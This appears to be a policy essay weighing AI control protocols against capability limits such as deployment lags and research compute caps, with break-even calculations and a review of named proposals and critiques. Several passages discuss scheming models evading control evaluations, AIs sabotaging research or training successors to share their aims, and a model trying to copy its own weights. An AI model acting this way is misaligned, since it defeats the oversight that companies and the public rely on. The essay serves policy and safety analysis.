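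In an August 2026 report, IFP expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left about four months to strengthen defences against cyberattacks. It suggested spending that time using AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software and rewriting old code in a safer programming language. It estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling roughly every five months, so every month of delay could make a real difference to defenders.

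According to the AI Futures Project, a deployment lag has two further advantages. It delays the point at which AIs doing a company's research could sabotage it or train the next model to share their aims. It also lets the public use a model before the company uses it for AI research, so outsiders can discover its faults first. If internal use came first, a company could build up abilities that nobody outside knew about, which IFP lists among the ways AI could concentrate power.

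But limits can also concentrate power. Carlsmith worries most about this at the international level, where enforcing restraint on everyone may leave fewer actors in control of AI development. He also fears that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states, and that a badly designed slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

### Checking that companies comply

Enforcing a cap on research compute requires knowing what every chip is doing. Dean and Larsen propose disclosures for which the company would log each job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it ran and on what kind of chip. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, capabilities research and other research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen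 projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

Sorting the jobs is the hardest step, because a lot of safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improved safety. This closes a loophole but discourages some useful safety research. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would instead have companies publish the code and results of research done with their required safety share. If a company used this share to advance capabilities, its competitors could use the discoveries too. However, safety researchers might then avoid testing the company's real production code so that it stays secret, which could make their work less relevant.

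Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If this means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Stricter caps need more accurate audits, because the same error would more than double the 5% left for capabilities research under the August proposal.

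Lifland argues that checking a lag requires much the same accounting, though it may look easier because the auditor seems to need only the model's age. The auditor has to confirm that no internal job runs a model that is still too new, and that the company has no hidden chips that could run one. The company could also get around the lag by paying an outside firm to do AI research with the newest model and send back the results, or by using a competitor's new model. For a testing period, annawang proposes that developers give an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. This would show which version existed on what date, but not whether staff had started using it early.

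The California bill would begin with much weaker checks. Developers would publish reports on their computing power, but independent verification would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect. Each developer could choose its own way of measuring computing power and would prefer one that made its research share look small. Lifland and colleagues also doubt that the penalties would be large enough. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day or a still unspecified share of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

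IFP thinks a government could already enforce domestic rules through the threat of legal action. An agreement with China would be much harder to check, because neither side would trust the other's auditors. Researchers are working on devices that estimate a data centre's workload from its power use, and on ways to rerun a sample of its computations without revealing secrets. None of this technology is mature, and IFP says that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on it. Until the technology improves, a reliable agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and a country that had agreed only to slow down might have to stop.

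## Whether control buys the same safety for less

Advocates of control expect it to cost less than capability limits. A developer that passes a control evaluation can keep using its best model and pays only for the safety measures, while a limit makes the developer give up that model, at least for a time or for some uses. Control is the better option if the measures cost less than the developer would lose by giving up the model, and if both approaches are equally safe.

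Governments and companies may also be more willing to accept control, which is why Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research prefers it to stricter plans. He thinks every workable plan has to be less than fully cautious somewhere. A weaker rule could do more good if it is more likely to become law. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with no rule. A strict limit would lower it to 1% but has only a 10% chance of becoming law. A control rule would lower it only to 4% but has a 60% chance. Campaigning for the limit leaves an expected risk of 9.1%, and campaigning for control leaves 6.4%.

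The political odds of passing either a control rule or a limit are hard to judge. Shlegeris reports that AI companies consider even his cautious version of control too costly, and he formed his view before the incidents of 2026. That November, Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that both Congress and the executive branch might soon be willing to constrain accelerating AI progress, with or without a deal with China. He says limits on computing power have become popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move some of its computing power from research to serving customers. If Leicht is right, a limit may now be easier to pass than a control rule.

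### The break-even on cost

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's newest model would produce output worth 100 in a year with no safety measures, and that the older model allowed under a limit would produce output worth 70. Control is then cheaper than the limit if its safety tax is below 30%. In the earlier cost estimate, the hypothetical company's safety tax was 12% if it had computing power to spare and 29% if it was short. Control would leave the company 18 units better off than the limit in the first case and only one unit better off in the second.

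A limit would have to be fairly strict to be this costly. The next table shows estimates of how much research progress a company could lose by waiting before it uses a new model for AI research. The estimates combine METR's doubling time of 3.6 months with Greenblatt's formula for software progress, and assume the worst case, in which research labour falls as much as the model's time horizon does.

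| Wait before research use | Most research progress lost |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% |
| 60 days | 19% |
| 90 days | 27% |
| 6 months | 47% |
| 9 months | 61% |

OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If a company with a fixed budget paid for that by running fewer AI researchers, the same formula gives a loss of about 10%. That is twice the largest loss a 14-day wait could cause, and it doesn't include the effects of reviewers, delay or forbidden uses. Control probably causes a much smaller loss than a nine-month lag, but it may well cause a larger one than the shortest waits that companies have proposed.

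Those short waits also achieve less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. A fair comparison has to hold safety equal, which is much harder than comparing costs.

### When the risks differ

Let t be the safety tax, r the older model's output as a share of the newest one's, and H the value of the harm on the same scale as the output of 100. If control carries an extra risk d compared with the limit, it is still the better choice while

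d × H < 100 × (1 − t − r)

With a tax of 15%, control leaves output worth 85, which is 15 more than the older model produces under the limit. If the harm is valued at 10,000, that advantage disappears once control carries 0.15 percentage points more risk than the limit. The table gives the break-even difference in risk for other values, with the older model's output held at 70.

| Safety tax | Control's advantage | Extra risk allowed if harm is 1,000 | If harm is 10,000 | If harm is 1,000,000 |
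|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 2.5 points | 0.25 points | 0.0025 points |
| 15% | 15 | 1.5 points | 0.15 points | 0.0015 points |
| 25% | 5 | 0.5 points | 0.05 points | 0.0005 points |

A control evaluation can't easily detect a difference as small as 0.15 percentage points. About 2,000 independent trials with no successful attack would support an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate per attempt, but they wouldn't rule out that the red team missed something. Redwood Research roughly estimates that the real chance of catastrophe from a schemer would probably be 5% to 20% even after an evaluation result below 1%. If the model has a one in ten chance of being a schemer, the overall risk is 0.5% to 2%.

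Some of that risk would exist under the limit too, since the older model might also scheme. But if the older model is too weak to do serious harm, nearly all of the risk is extra, and it is between 3 and 13 times the break-even level. Control would be the better choice only if the chance that the model is a schemer were below 3%, or below 0.75% at the pessimistic end of Redwood's range. The case for control would then depend on evidence about the model's motives, which advocates of control had hoped to do without.

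A company may reach a different answer from the public. If only a tenth of the harm would fall on the company, it would count a loss of 1,000 instead of 10,000 and accept ten times as much extra risk. A regulator therefore can't rely on the company's own calculation to choose between control and a capability limit.

KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the stakes of over-regulating AI are minuscule compared with those of under-regulating it. This matches the table's last column, where even a large saving would justify almost no extra risk. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to keep it stopped for an extremely long time, so most of the benefits would be delayed, not lost.

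A very high H does not always favour the limit, though, because limits can create their own risks. If holding back one company let a more careless rival build the most powerful model, the limit might carry more total risk than control. The extra risk d would then be negative, and raising H would strengthen the case for control.

### As models become more capable

The advantage of keeping the newest model grows if each model is much better than the last. Suppose a later model's predecessor produces half as much, and faster agents and harder reviews have raised the safety tax to 25%. Control's advantage then rises from 15 to 25. But if the harm the model could do has grown tenfold relative to its output, to 100,000, the extra risk that would cancel control's advantage falls from 0.15 percentage points to 0.025.

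So control can save more money while leaving less room for error, and the actual extra risk probably rises too. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, considers superhuman strategies the main difficulty in restricting what an AI can do, since an advanced model might seek power in ways that people could not have thought of. Control therefore has an upper limit, and a company near that limit would rely on its control measures most when it had the least reason to trust the test.

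Advocates could reply that some of the extra output would be safety research, which should lower later risks. How much this research would help depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Lifland does not think anyone is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. If he is right, models may become too capable to control before the research that control makes possible is finished.

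### Competition

If only one company gives up its best model, it may lose more than 30% of its output, because customers can move to a rival. It would lose fewer customers by adopting control and keeping the model. This reason for preferring control mostly disappears when a rule binds every competitor equally. It is also weaker when the alternative is a deployment lag, because customers can still use the newest model immediately.

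Amodei thinks competition can spread safety practices as well as discourage them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A well-run control evaluation could spread this way, and the recruits it attracted would offset part of the tax. The effect is probably stronger for practices that leave a company's competitive position intact than for giving up its best model.

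Control helps a company less if the company has no time to spare when its models become too capable to control. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, interprets Anthropic's behaviour as a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. Anthropic has not announced such a plan. CA23 objects that the lead would probably be less than a month, far short of the one to three years that Redwood Research hoped for in 2024.

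A company that pauses alone might also lose less than it seems. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody else pauses. The company could define the pause around its existing teams, which would be less disruptive than a definition agreed across the industry. It would keep its current products and could still improve its safety measures.

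### If a failed test stops the work

A developer can't count on passing. Using the earlier numbers, let q be its chance of failing, and suppose that a failure means going back to the older model for the year. The expected output is

85(1 − q) + 70q = 85 − 15q

This never falls below the 70 that the limit would allow. But if a failure stops all the company's AI work for the year, the expected output is 85(1 − q), which falls below 70 once q, the chance of failing, exceeds about 18%. If the halt lasts only half a year, the break-even is about 35%.

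The effect of a pause depends as much on what it stops as on how long it lasts. Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of a model's training, by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. He thinks this estimate is slightly low. A rule that halted only training would therefore slow progress very little, while a rule that also barred the use of the model in research would slow it more and cost more.

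As models approach the point where control fails, the chance of failing an honest test approaches 100%. A control rule then works as a capability limit, but developers also have to pay for the evaluation.

### Westover's case against waiting for safety cases

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes making safety cases the main way to slow AI development. Under the system he criticises, before deploying a model, a company has to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it cannot, it stops development until it has answered their concerns. A control evaluation would be one kind of evidence in a safety case.

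He first supposes that auditors had a magic box that could determine whether any deployment would directly cause harm. He thinks relying on the box alone would still be a mistake, because it would allow full speed until a model became dangerous. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

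The box would also not cover theft, though a stolen model or research discovery can be dangerous even if the company never deploys anything. Westover accepts that poor security does not prove that companies should pause now, since they might do better to continue until their models could help secure their systems, and pause then. He objects that a rule about deployments leaves security out of the decision.

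Waiting also makes it harder to persuade others to slow down. A promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe because it is easy to make, whereas a company that slows down today shows that it will accept the drawbacks. If the danger arrives suddenly, governments may have too little time to negotiate. Westover adds that companies might avoid releasing models, or testing them on tasks where the models could misbehave, since either might reveal a reason to stop. The public would then know less about what the most advanced models can do.

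Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make judgements with no principled basis about complicated and disputed evidence, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, so that companies carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". He also worries, though less, that regulators could favour some companies and that a pause could last long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first.

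Ideally, he would have a competent organisation continually decide how much and what kind of AI research should go ahead, but he doesn't think anyone could agree on or legislate for that. As a stopgap, he suggests a six-month deployment lag, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, a cap on research computing power, or some combination of these. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. He thinks the Hugging Face incident and recent security failures are already enough evidence that going at full speed is unsafe.

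### Replies

A rule can slow development earlier than the one Westover criticises does. elifland and romeo report that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal deployment to moving computing power away from research, mostly within a system based on risk assessment. Blocking internal deployment would stop a model from speeding up work on its successor, even if the model would never have been released to the public. elifland and romeo, who lean slightly towards research compute caps, think the two approaches are close enough that campaigners should back whichever is significantly more feasible.

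A regulator could also require a safety margin to cover the time a company takes to stop its work. If stopping takes two months and AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon grows by almost half before the work stops. The safety measures would have to hold against a model that much more capable than the one tested. Testers would have to imitate that model by giving the red team more time and help, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

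Amodei's proposed assessments would partly address theft, because they would cover security as well as alignment and monitoring. Companies would have to complete one each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and a company that could not protect a model's weights might fail even if its monitoring was excellent. But the proposal does not address the theft of research ideas, which are valuable before anyone uses them to train a model. Westover's objection still holds for those ideas, and a limit that slows research deals with it better.

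The charge of unprincipled judgement applies less to the success rate that a control evaluation measures than to using that rate to predict what will happen in real use. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that established safety engineering methods work for advanced AI, because applying them raises unsettled scientific questions. He notes that engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use, not from adversaries. A control evaluation does consider adversaries, but it still needs a boundary around the system, and its result doesn't cover thieves and rival companies if the boundary leaves them out.

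Setting limits requires judgement too. Westover's suggested caps on research computing power run from zero to 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026, and there is no mature science for choosing between them. But an auditor can check whether a company has obeyed a cap without deciding whether its model is safe. Lifland thinks disputed judgements about blocking models are unavoidable for now. He would still give the government the power to block them, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own benefits against risks to the public.

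Whether audits become a formality depends largely on what happens when auditors object. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. A control rule with a fixed pass mark, an independent red team and heavy penalties would be harder to reduce to a formality. Companies and regulators would have to accept those terms in advance, and current arrangements with outside evaluators fall well short of them.

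### Would control hide useful warnings?

Some critics object that control measures which stop current models from misbehaving, but would fail against later ones, prevent the small disasters that might persuade society to act in time. They argue that current models pose little catastrophic risk and that later ones will pose more, as GabrielKS explains in *The Warning Shot vs. Doom Balance Is Better for White-Box Control*. On this view, it would have been bad if OpenAI's control measures had been strong enough to stop the Hugging Face break-in, which did fairly little damage and was an effective warning.

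Suppose an incident does 10 units of harm and lowers the chance of a later 10,000-unit harm by half a percentage point. As a warning, the incident prevents 50 units of expected harm, five times what it causes. But nobody can choose how bad an incident will be. If one such incident in 200 caused 10,000 units of harm instead, the expected harm per incident would rise by about 50 units, and incidents like this would no longer reduce harm overall.

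GabrielKS replies that the argument is weaker against white-box control, which uses a model's internal activity, than against black-box control, which uses only its inputs and outputs. The comparison depends on how catastrophic risk, the value of a warning and the effectiveness of control each change over time. By this reasoning, a measure does the most harm if it prevents incidents while warnings are valuable and then fails when models become dangerous. The argument is therefore weaker against white-box methods only to the extent that they keep working on more capable models.

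A company can also produce warnings without anyone being harmed. If its monitor catches a model trying to copy its own weights, publishing the evidence could alert people before anything leaves the company. Publishing a red team's successful attack could do the same. Such warnings would probably shock people less than a real break-in, and a company has reasons to keep them quiet. A control rule should therefore require companies to disclose caught attempts and failed tests. Otherwise, control can make the danger less visible, as critics argue.

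### Combining control with a limit

One way to combine the two is to lift a capability limit for companies that pass a control evaluation. Every company might start under a six-month deployment lag, and a company that passed an evaluation for AI research could use its newest model sooner. In the break-even example, passing would raise its output from 70 to 85. The company would have a reason to improve its safety measures, and the limit would stay in place until it had evidence that they worked.

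The same reward gives companies a reason to press for an easy test, and a company that passed could pull ahead of its rivals and pressure them to follow. A regulator could reduce both problems by shortening the wait instead of ending it. By the earlier estimates, cutting a lag from six months to 60 days would lower the most a company could lose from 47% of its research progress to 19%. The remaining lag would still slow the company somewhat if the test had missed something.

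Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days could work this way, because he would let a qualified agency extend it substantially. A developer could run its control evaluation while it was waiting anyway, and the agency could extend the wait if the developer failed. Amodei also wants a defined process for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions, and publishing a pass mark in advance would help.

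Leicht would combine three measures in sequence: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and limits on the speed of progress. He also distinguishes pacing from safety legislation. Someone could support slower progress without any safety tests, to give legislators and people who defend computer systems more time. Passing a control evaluation would be a reason to lift a limit meant only to prevent harm by the model itself, but not one meant to provide that time, because the evaluation doesn't test whether hospitals have repaired their software or Congress has passed a law.

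Each part of a combined rule also needs the other. Carlsmith says safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities when necessary. Safety measures belong to the first and control evaluations to the second, but a failed evaluation protects nobody unless someone can make the company stop. The disclosures of computing power that Dean and Larsen propose would help here, and they expect such disclosures to benefit nearly every approach to pacing, including those built on safety requirements. Logs of how much computing power went into capabilities research could also help an auditor find internal work that the monitors had missed.
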